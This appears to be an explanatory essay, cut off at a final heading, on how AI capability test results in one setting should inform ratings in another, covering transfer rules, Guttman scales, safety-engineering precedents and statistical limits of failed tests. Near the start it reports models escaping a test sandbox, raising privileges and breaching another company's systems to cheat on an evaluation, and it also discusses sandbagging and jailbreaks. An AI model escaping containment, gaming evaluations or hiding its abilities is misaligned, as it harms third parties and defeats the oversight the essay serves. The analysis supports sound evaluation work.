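# How Capability Findings in One Setting Should Affect Ratings in Another

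## Capability ratings, settings and the proposed one-way rule

A capability rating is a judgement that an AI model has reached a defined level of ability in some domain, such as "High" in cybersecurity. Developers and public testing bodies base these ratings on tests in a few situations, and companies use the ratings to decide which protections a model needs before release. Customers then use the model in many situations that no one tested. A rating therefore nearly always depends on a view about which findings carry over from one situation to another.

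In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to the company's preliminary account, which Carter Musheno retells in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models also exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, raised their own privileges and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Suppose a rater must judge one of these models for a routine office job, sorting invoices and answering help-desk tickets. Should the rater treat the office assistant as a capable intruder? Should the employer take the break-in as evidence that it will sort invoices correctly? In the reverse case, another model has closed tickets and repaired small scripts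 in an office for six months without a serious mistake, but nobody has ever tested it on an attack. The rater must judge what it could do against a well-defended network.

The laboratory and the office are different settings. A setting includes the domain, the task, the tools, the safeguards and the stakes. The stakes are how much harm would follow if the model used the capability badly. The model's affordances are the tools, access, time, computing power and outside help available to it in that setting.

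Two settings can share a label but differ in most other ways. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends writing down the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period for both the evidence and the conclusion of an inference, because a broad term can hide a change in any of them. "Cybersecurity" covers both breaking into systems and help-desk work, and "the model" may mean a bare research version or a filtered product. In one of Reynolds's examples, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

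### Capability, performance and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when someone applies suitable prompting, tools and effort to the task. Performance is what it does on a particular occasion, and propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. In the Hugging Face incident, the break-in was a performance that revealed a capability, and the models' use of hacking to cheat is evidence about their propensities. Capability and propensity can occur separately. CSIS points out that a model may obediently help a malicious user, or may break rules in an attempt to be helpful.

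Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the ability the task demands, a sets how sharply success rises around b, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity, however, can be too strong as well as too weak, so the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, to make success likely only when the propensity lies within a band. In the paper's example, a model that likes red must pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can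 have a much stronger preference for red and still pick correctly.

They then raised and lowered traits such as risk aversion in six families of language models, and found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. They tested propensity with easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of ability would not affect the results. This separates the two quantities cleanly, but answering such questions is very different from carrying out a network intrusion.

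The proposed rule concerns only capability. A rater who applies the laboratory finding to the office makes no claim about how often the model would attempt an attack there.

### Abilities that a model has but does not show

*Abilities* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes specific abilities from general ones. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve, since nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. A model that can break into networks is in much the same position when an office gives it no terminal or internet connection. The entry also distinguishes global abilities, which hold across a wide range of conditions, from local ones. A player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court still has a general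 ability when she is at home, but it is a local one. A model's laboratory success could be local in the same way if it depends on one prompt format and a large computing budget.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the old philosophical idea that to have an ability is to succeed if one tries. On their account, a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions (a way of prompting it, a way of sampling its output) in which it reliably succeeds, across a range of cases, whenever it "tries". By this they make no claim about intentions; a model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at addition.

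One way to check whether a model is adding is to vary the input. The answer should change when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to output 57 for every question would fail this check, even though 57 is the correct answer to 23 + 34.

This account explains how safety training can change a model's behaviour without removing its abilities. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences makes a model far less likely to attempt hate speech, but that an attempt would still succeed, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) can bring the behaviour back. A perfect content filter, which acts from outside the model, would similarly leave its general ability in place but remove the ability specific to that deployment. The answer to "can this model attack a network?" may therefore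 differ between the model and the office product built on it, so raters have to specify which of the two they are rating.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a weakness in their account. If training were so effective that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt an act, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. They suggest requiring that some route to the act be practically available to the model, and they would measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

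Memorisation produces a different mismatch. A model that has memorised the answers to a test lacks the general ability, but it has the specific ability to answer correctly in any deployment where all the questions are familiar. Its success there is real, but a rater can infer almost nothing from it about other settings.

### Thresholds, ratings and tests

A capability threshold is a preset level of ability at which a developer has said it will act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some companies' frameworks require particular safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in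 place.

A rating places a model on a scale of capability levels. The UK government's AI Security Institute grades cybersecurity tasks by the expertise they require, from that of technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-state actors. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends using such a scale as a proxy for real-world risk, because estimating the risk directly would require modelling attackers' and defenders' resources and the ease of adoption.

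Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* outlines four steps that dangerous-capability tests typically follow. First, the tester chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model would plant in a company's code each month. Second, the tester chooses a proxy task, a safer or simpler job from which to infer ability on the dangerous one. The third step, called elicitation, is to get the best performance out of the model that prompting, equipment or further training will yield. Finally, the tester extrapolates from the proxy to the original measure.

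A low score can understate a model's ability. The model may have refused some of the questions, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. The model may also have deliberately scored below its ability, which is called strategic underperformance or sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model might do this to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

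Some tests take much more effort than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may simply compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer can check whether the model supplies a skill whose absence now holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In the most demanding tests, novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model, and the developer compares the results. Even the simple comparison of scores depends on findings in one setting carrying over to another. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate with wider abilities, ideally so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk domains without testing exhaustively in them.

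Evaluators cannot test a model under every condition. CSIS lists prompts, tools, supporting software, time and user expertise among the things that change a model's performance, and ten options for each would make 100,000 combinations. A safe test also cannot reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis, and CSIS adds that after the recent failures of containment, a test should not reproduce them perfectly. Harding and Sharadin observe that most abilities have no benchmark, and evaluators infer them from results on something else.

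### The rule

The proposed one-way rule covers how a capability finding in one setting should affect the rating in another. It applies to a capability at a defined level in two settings, a higher-risk setting H and a lower-risk setting L.

- If a model has shown the capability at that level in H, the rater assumes that it has the capability at that level in L.
- If a model has shown the capability at that level only in L, the rater does not assume that it has the capability at that level in H.

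Downward transfer means carrying a finding from H to L, and upward transfer means carrying one from L to H. The rule allows downward transfer by default, but not upward transfer.

Downward transfer would let the rater in the opening case skip a separate test of hacking ability in the office. It would also require the rater to include the laboratory finding in the office rating, which would trigger any protections that depend on that rating, even if the assistant had only sorted invoices there. The rule as stated does not specify how much evidence from the office would overturn the assumption that the ability carries over.

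Withholding upward transfer means requiring more evidence. Six months of closed tickets would not entitle the rater to record an ability to attack a well-defended network; somebody would have to test for that ability, in the high-risk setting or on a proxy task close to it. Until then, the rater treats the question as open rather than recording that the ability is absent, and a developer can still act on that uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The rule allows a precautionary rating of this sort because such a rating does not assert a demonstrated capability.

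The rule ranks settings by risk, not by difficulty. Reading a drug dose off a label is easier than solving a hard chess problem, but only a mistake with the dose can kill someone. Whether a ranking by risk can support conclusions about ability depends on how one orders the settings.

### Hazard ratings and competence ratings

In the opening case, deciding whether to guard against the office assistant and deciding whether to rely on it call for different ratings. A hazard rating is used to decide which protections a model needs, and one achievable success can be enough to justify it. A competence rating is used to decide whether people can rely on the model, so it requires consistent success. Harding and Sharadin allow for this difference by letting the threshold for reliability depend on the capability. With hate speech, for example, they say evaluators may be concerned if the model produces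 it in any situation.

A success rate that is too low for ordinary work can be high enough for an attacker. An employer would stop using a model that got the payroll right only once in twenty attempts. But if a model succeeds at a certain intrusion once in twenty attempts, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts, and loses nothing by failing, has a better than 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994).

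Competence also depends heavily on the surroundings. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports how often weak, mid-level and strong AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) produced defects in a baseline context and an engineered one, with about 1,667 turns for each combination of agent level and context.

| Agent | Defect rate, baseline context | Defect rate, engineered context |
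|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Mid-level | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% |

An employer could have predicted an agent's defect rate far better from its context than from whether it was strong or mid-level, a distinction with almost no predictive value. Capability still mattered at the bottom of the scale, where weak agents went wrong in more than half their turns even with the engineered context.

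A mistaken assumption therefore has different consequences under the two ratings. If a rater wrongly carries a hazard finding down from the laboratory to the office, the office pays for safeguards it did not need. If the rater wrongly carries a competence finding down, the office may trust its payroll to a model that can break into servers but makes arithmetic errors. Refusing to carry findings up to a harder setting is cautious for competence, because nobody then gives a model control of a power grid based on its work with spreadsheets. For hazard, the same refusal could leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards, unless somebody runs the harder test or assigns a precautionary rating in the meantime.

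## When success in one setting implies success in another

A rater who calls one setting riskier than another could mean that its task is harder (demand), that the model has more power to act there (affordances), or that misuse would do more harm (stakes). These often go together. A bank's network is harder to break into than a hobbyist's website, and a break-in at the bank does more damage. But two settings can rank differently on each of the three, and what success in one setting implies about the other depends on which of them differ. Evaluators have no settled doctrine on this. The argument here is derived from the definitions of capability and setting, and a rater would have to check the assumptions behind each step.

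### Demand

When two tasks draw on the same ability and allow the same tools, time and help, a model should succeed at the less demanding one at least as often. In the formula from educational testing, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability and b is the task's demand, a lower b makes success more likely. For example, a model that breaks into a well-defended network in half its attempts should break into a less well-defended one at least half the time.

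This inference assumes that one ability, θ, governs both tasks. Breaking into servers and running a payroll may draw on different abilities, in which case success at one doesn't imply success at the other. The inference also assumes that a, the steepness of the curve, is the same for both tasks. Suppose a model has ability 2. On a hard task with b = 1 and a = 3, it succeeds 95% of the time. On an easier task with b = 0 but a = 0.5, perhaps because luck matters more, it succeeds only 73% of the time. An employer who needs 90% reliability on the easier task therefore can't infer it from the model's success on the harder one. If the employer needs only 50%, the inference holds whatever the values of a, because the formula gives a success rate of at least 50% exactly when θ is at least b.

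When one task is a necessary part of another, the inference needs neither assumption. If an intrusion always begins with a scan of the network, every successful intrusion includes a successful scan, so the model completes the scan at least as often as it completes the intrusion. The reverse inference, from the part to the whole, is very weak. Suppose the intrusion has five steps and the model gets each of them right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole intrusion succeeds in 33% of attempts (0.8⁵). If each attempt fails at exactly one step, the intrusion never succeeds.

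### Affordances

Stronger equipment makes a task easier and a setting riskier. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use those affordances. Both count as help here, because a terminal is of little use to a model that is not allowed to run commands in it.

Suppose setting L gives a model everything that setting H gives it, and possibly more. If the model succeeds at a task in H, it can succeed at the same task in L by using the same method and ignoring the extras. Because capability concerns the best the model can do, having more methods to choose from cannot reduce it.

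Inferring that a model that succeeds with a few tools would also succeed with more assumes that the extra tools don't hurt its performance. This is usually reasonable for capability, because a tester can remove tools that get in the way. It is less safe for everyday performance, where an assistant with forty tools may pick the wrong one. The inference therefore supports hazard ratings better than competence ratings.

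Stix and colleagues recommend limiting affordances as far as feasible to reduce risk. If a rater ranks two settings by risk and they differ only in affordances, the one with more affordances ranks as riskier. Success in the lower-risk setting then implies success in the higher-risk one, which is the opposite of the one-way rule.

Many pairs of settings cannot be ranked by their affordances, because each offers something the other lacks. For example, one may have an internet connection and the other a terminal.

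### Stakes

Suppose a program controls the pumps at a waterworks and an exact copy of it controls nothing. If the attacker has the same tools in both cases, a model that can exploit a flaw in either program can exploit it in the other. The derivations for demand and affordances don't depend on the harm that would follow, so a difference in stakes alone doesn't imply a difference in ability.

The one-way rule is therefore too strict where two settings differ only in stakes. Testers build copies of important systems to draw conclusions about the originals. No copy is perfect, but its imperfections are differences in demand or affordances, such as fewer defenders or a simpler network, and a rater can examine those differences.

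Stakes may still affect what a model does. A model might refuse to attack a waterworks it recognises as real, but that refusal reflects its propensity rather than its capability. Stakes also roughly indicate how demanding a task is, because owners tend to defend valuable systems better. However, easy tasks, such as reading a drug label, can also have high stakes.

### Combining the orderings

Success in H implies success in L, at the same rate or better, if two conditions hold:

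- H's task is at least as demanding as L's, when the model has the same help for both.
- L offers at least as much help as H.

The proof has two steps. First, replacing H's task with L's easier one while keeping H's help cannot lower the success rate. Second, adding whatever further help L offers cannot lower it either. The first condition has to hold the help constant because help changes how demanding a task is, as when a calculator makes long multiplication trivial.

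Success in a high-risk setting implies success in a lower-risk one only if the high-risk setting is at least as demanding and gives the model no more help. If either condition fails, the model may still succeed in the lower-risk setting, but the rater needs a measurement to know. Even when both conditions hold, the rater can infer only that the model would succeed at least as often as it did in the original setting. A low success rate on a hard intrusion may therefore support a hazard rating for an easier one, but not a competence rating.

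Dangerous-capability tests often fail the second condition, because testers may use a helpful-only version, attack tools and a large computing budget. The office assistant refuses some requests, has no terminal and stops after a few minutes. Success in the laboratory shows what the underlying model can do with the help the assistant lacks, but not that this product can break into a network as it stands. The rater then needs to find out whether a user could supply that help, for instance by jailbreaking the assistant or connecting it to a terminal.

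### Four security settings

In a hypothetical example, a model has to break into a computer system in each of four settings. These are a bank's well-defended network, a laboratory's faithful copy of that network, an office's old file server, and a classroom's faithful copy of that server.

| Setting | Demand | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | High | Terminal, two hours |
| Laboratory | High | Terminal, attack tools, no refusals, two days |
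| Office | Low | Terminal, two hours |
| Classroom | Low | Terminal, attack tools, no refusals, two days |

The next table records whether success in the setting on the left implies success in the setting at the top.

| Success in | Bank | Laboratory | Office | Classroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory | No | – | No | Yes |
| Office | No | No | – | Yes |
| Classroom | No | No | No | – |

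The laboratory and the office are the only pair of settings in which success in either one doesn't imply success in the other. The laboratory's task is harder, but the model has more help with it. A rater might well rank the laboratory as riskier because of the attack tools and the missing refusals, and then mistakenly use the one-way rule to infer success in the office from success in the laboratory.

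Whether success in one of these two settings implies success in the other depends on how much the extra help raises the model's effective ability. In this example, the model's ability is 1, the high demand is 3, the low demand is 2 and the sharpness is 1, with the size of the increase from the extra help left open.

| Setting | Success rate if the help adds 3 | Success rate if the help adds 0.5 |
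|---|---|---|
| Bank | 12% | 12% |
| Laboratory | 73% | 18% |
| Office | 27% | 27% |
| Classroom | 88% | 38% |

The office rate is at least as high as the laboratory rate if and only if the extra help in the laboratory is worth no more than the difference in demand, which is 1 here. A rater could estimate what the help is worth by repeating the laboratory test without it.

A small change to a setting can mean that success there no longer implies success elsewhere. If the model had internet access only at the bank, it might have succeeded there by looking up a published attack. Success at the bank would then no longer imply success in the other three settings, and every "yes" in the top row would become a "no". This could easily happen, because testers isolate their laboratories for safety. Putting a hospital's live records on the classroom server would greatly raise the stakes but not change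 the table.

### Guttman scales

In 1944, the American-Israeli social scientist Louis Guttman described a way to check data for this kind of ordering. In one standard example, researchers ask people whether they would accept immigrants as residents of their country, as neighbours or as a child's spouse. Someone who accepts one of these relationships would be expected to accept the more distant ones too. If everyone answers this way, the questions form a Guttman scale, and each person's number of "yes" answers is enough to reconstruct all of their answers.

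Here are invented results for five models in the four security settings, where 1 means success.

| Model | Classroom | Office | Laboratory | Bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

On a scale running from classroom to bank, a total of 2 should mean success in the classroom and the office. Model C succeeded in the classroom and the laboratory instead, so two of its four results differ from the prediction. The coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the number of errors divided by the number of responses:

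1 − 2/20 = 0.90

Researchers count errors in several ways. Changing one of C's results would restore a perfect pattern, and counting that as one error gives 0.95. Swapping the office and laboratory columns would not produce a perfect pattern, because B would then be the exception.

A coefficient can also be high because nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, some of the settings. In this table, predicting the more common result in each column would already get 15 of the 20 responses right. Making two errors instead of five closes only three-fifths of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so 0.90 is less impressive than it looks.

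A Guttman scale assumes that tasks can be ranked by how much of a single ability they require, and that a model with enough of that ability always passes. It is also a hypothesis about a particular population, so a scale that fits last year's models may not fit a new one. Perfect scales are rare, and language models sometimes fail easier tasks after passing harder ones.

However, the test itself may be at fault. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses a looser form of the same idea to find faulty benchmark questions. If the questions measure one ability, models that do better on one should tend to do better on the others. For each pair of questions, the method fits the best curve that never falls, measures how much of the variation in one question the curve explains, and adds a minus sign if the two questions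 are negatively related. A question that is weakly or negatively related to most of the others may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. Across three AI benchmark datasets and two sets of human test results, this measure was consistently among the best at ranking bad questions ahead of good ones.

A rater who finds a model failing an "easier" task should therefore check the task before giving up on the ordering. But the condition that Hardy and colleagues use is too weak to support a transfer by itself, because a tendency across many models does not guarantee that a particular model that passed the hard question can pass the easy one. They also rely on the hypothesis that one ability dominates language models' results because the models are all trained to predict internet text.

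### Prerequisites without a single line

Models B and C do not fit the Guttman scale, but they are consistent with the table of implications. Both succeeded in the classroom, as their other successes require, and the derivation does not establish whether the office or the laboratory should come first. The theory of knowledge spaces can represent this. The mathematical psychologists Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced it in 1985 to describe what a student has mastered and is ready to learn.

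The simplest version uses a prerequisite relation. Task x is a prerequisite of task y if everyone who has mastered y has also mastered x. A possible state of knowledge is then a set of tasks that contains all the prerequisites of its members. In the security example, the classroom is a prerequisite of the office and of the laboratory, and all three are prerequisites of the bank. Of the 16 conceivable combinations of success and failure, this allows six:

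- no successes
- classroom only
- classroom and office
- classroom and laboratory
- classroom, office and laboratory
- all four settings

A Guttman scale of four tasks allows only five combinations of results, so it cannot fit both B's results and C's. The prerequisite relation fits the results of all five models with no errors.

The relation assumes that a prerequisite cannot be bypassed, but not that success in both settings depends on a single underlying ability. Arithmetic teachers can be fairly confident that a pupil who does long division can subtract. Evaluators have less reason for such confidence about AI models, since a model might reach the bank's data with a memorised attack and fail on the office's older server.

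Knowledge spaces can also allow for alternative routes to the same success. If a model could enter the bank either by exploiting a software flaw or by deceiving an employee, its success shows that it has at least one of those skills, but not which one. A rater would need to look at how the model got in before crediting it with either skill in another setting.

### Turning a curve into a level

In practice evaluators often want a single number. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how the AI security company gets one:

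1. Build separate evaluations for each level of difficulty, with clear scoring and reproducible conditions.
2. Run each evaluation several times, because models perform inconsistently.
3. Calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each level.
4. Plot success against difficulty.
5. Choose a success threshold in advance, such as 10%.
6. Report the difficulty at which the curve crosses the threshold.

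Two invented models show how this works and where it depends on the ordering.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 100% | 90% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| Model G | 100% | 40% | 8% | 20% | 2% |

If straight lines join the points, F's curve crosses 10% at level 4.5 and 95% at level 1.5. A 10% threshold suits a hazard rating and a 95% threshold suits a competence rating, so anyone who quotes a capability level has to quote its threshold too.

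G's curve falls below 10% just below level 3, rises above it, and falls below it again at about level 4.6. Irregular notes that the curve typically does not rise with difficulty, which the method requires to give a single answer. If it does rise, a cautious rater would use the last crossing for a hazard rating and the first for a competence rating.

The ordering also matters within each level. A 15% success rate at level 4 could mean that the model occasionally solves every task there, or that it always solves a few tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, the level poorly predicts whether the model will solve any particular task. The result also applies only when the model has the same help it had during the tests. A level measured with attack tools may be too high for a product without them.

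Irregular assesses risk separately from capability levels. Its analysts work out which combinations of capabilities would make a given attack possible, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the minimum levels in any one combination. A high level in one capability therefore cannot make up for a missing one. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails to chosen targets does not make a fully autonomous attack on a large company's network possible, but the risk changes greatly if the model also has basic skill in exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

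### A precedent from safety engineering

Safety engineers already let a qualification for a demanding use cover a less demanding one. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the failure ranges for a safety function that has to act less than once a year on average. At SIL 1, the average probability that the function fails when it has to act is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. At SIL 4, it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

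What engineers loosely call a "SIL 3 component" is one that can support safety functions "with a safety integrity level up to" 3, so they may also use it at SIL 1. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* takes this definition from a 2005 explanation by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard. The explanation adds that a SIL is not a property of a component, and that using a SIL 3 component is not enough to make the whole function reach that level.

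The standard's 2010 edition gives components a rating called systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. It concerns failures caused by mistakes in design, installation or use, rather than random hardware faults. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) quotes the definition, which ties the rating to a specified safety function and to use in line with the component's safety manual. Permission to use a component at lower levels comes from the "up to" in the earlier explanation and from the way the requirements tighten as the level rises; the definition does not mention such use.

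Downward transfer works here largely because the standard turns risk into a reliability requirement. Analysts estimate how much a safety function must reduce a risk, and this determines how often the function may fail. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the maximum probability of failure is 0.005, so the function may fail no more than once in 200 demands. A component that fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore meets that limit. AI evaluators have no such method for deriving a requirement from a risk.

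The development requirements for each level also mostly include those for the level below. In the tables that Reeve reproduces, project management is mandatory at every level, with low effectiveness sufficient at SIL 1 and 2, medium required at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. There are a few exceptions, such as evidence from field experience, which is recommended up to SIL 3 but not at SIL 4.

The transfer also requires the same function and conditions. In Reeve's sample data sheet, a position sensor is rated SC 2 for temperatures from −20 to +70 °C, but its digital communications have not been assessed for safety use. An engineer could not cite that rating for the digital output, or for use in a furnace at 90 °C, even if the new job required only SIL 1. Similarly, according to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, software has no integrity level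 in isolation from the system it belongs to.

The standard also permits limited upward transfer. Two SC 2 components that back each other up can together count as SC 3 if they are sufficiently independent, but adding more cannot raise the rating further. Engineers have to justify the independence by analysing whether a common cause could make both components fail, such as a design error shared by two copies of the same sensor.

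IEC 61508 is thus a precedent for treating success under a strict reliability requirement as success under a looser one, within the same function. If a model extracts totals from a company's invoices with fewer than one error in 10,000, the company can use it for the same kind of invoice, with the same tools, where one error in 100 would be acceptable. The precedent does not extend to different functions, such as trusting the model with payroll because it can break into a bank's systems.

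## Why failures support weaker conclusions than successes

If success in one setting implies success in another, then inability in the second implies inability in the first. In the security example, a model that can break into the bank can also break into the office's old file server, so a model that can't break into the file server can't break into the bank either. In principle, this inference is as reliable as the one from success. But testers observe only that a model did not break in with certain prompts and tools in the time allowed, not that it was unable to.

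Testers can conclude more from a success than from a failure. When a model breaks into a system by its own skill, they know it can do so under those conditions. A failure rules out only the combination of conditions they tested, and the model might still succeed under others.

### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main reason is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do. Further training, a new way of interacting with the model, or better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools, plan and retry) could enable it to succeed at tasks it had failed.

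CyberSecEval 2 tests how well models find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A rater who had recorded 5% as the model's ability would have understated it by a factor of at least 14.

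Barnett and Thiergart also question the inference that a model can't carry out an attack because it lacks the component skills. A model that fails at every component may seem safe, but it could learn the missing skills from material that a user puts in its prompt. This weakens the argument from the file server to the bank, because a model may later gain a prerequisite that it lacks now.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. For this kind of misuse, testers only need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could, not the most it can do. Testers can have advantages, such as a helpful-only version of the model or permission to train it further on the dangerous skill. If they still fail, an attacker without those advantages will probably fail too. The advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained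 model) or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and in 2024 they judged that existing evaluations fell short of this standard. They make no exception for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that testers missed or that it hid by underperforming on purpose.

A failed test can support an upper bound on what a particular kind of attacker could do with a model, but not a bound on the model's capabilities that holds under all conditions.

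### What a run of failures excludes

Once a tester has fixed the conditions, statistics can show how much a run of failures excludes. If the model succeeds at a rate p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
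|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

For more than a few dozen attempts, the 95% bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were at or above the bound, a run with no successes would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the rater had reason to believe before the test.

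Ruling out a 1% success rate is a weak result if attackers can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To hold that chance to 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%, and a tester would need 5,841 failures in a row to establish that. For the same 5% limit, the tester needs about 58 consecutive failures for every attempt the attacker can make.

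The same arithmetic applies to a competence rating, with successes and failures exchanged. To show with 95% confidence that a model gets the payroll right at least 99% of the time, an employer needs 299 correct payrolls in a row. At the same confidence level, a single correct payroll shows only that the success rate is at least 5%. The same limit applies to good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, cautions that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

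Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turn the claim that a capability is absent into a formal test. The tester names a threshold in advance, such as a 1% success rate, and may declare the capability absent only if the results would be improbable at that rate or above. The paper adds two tools that matter in practice:

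- **Stopping early.** After each trial, a sequential test compares how well the results so far fit a dangerous rate and a safe one, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. When the capability really is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.
- **Correcting for many capabilities.** Suppose a developer tests for 20 dangerous capabilities, and the model's success rate is exactly at the threshold for each. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 64%. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 20. Excluding a 1% rate for each capability then takes 597 clean trials instead of 299.

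Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Small tests can also deny a clean result to a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. For example, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts, even though its rate is below a 1% threshold.

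### The bound covers only what the tester sampled

All of these bounds describe attempts like the ones in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that they imply little about other attempts. (Red-teamers attack a model to find out how it can be made to misbehave.) A model might produce harmful output only in response to one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of its real use. A test of any size could then find no harm, even though the rate of harm in use was close to 100%. To draw any conclusion about use, the rater has to assume some link between the prompts in the test and the prompts in use.

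In the security example, 299 failed attacks on the classroom's server without internet access rule out a 1% success rate under those conditions. They don't limit the success rate at an office where the model can look up a published attack. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows the same problem in real data. More trials with the old scaffolding would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but they would not have shown that 71% was possible.

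Kaur measured one such gap by comparing two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real conversations with chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary users, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

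The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many variants of a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts would exclude a rate of 0.57% if the prompts were independent. With ten variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 274 independent prompts, too few to exclude a rate of 1%. Kaur calls the correction rough, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

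The same problem is more serious when an expert spends a day probing a model. If each of 100 probes builds on the answers to the last, together they count as one trial. A second trial would have to start fresh, with another expert or at least no memory of the first attempt.

### When a failure is strong evidence

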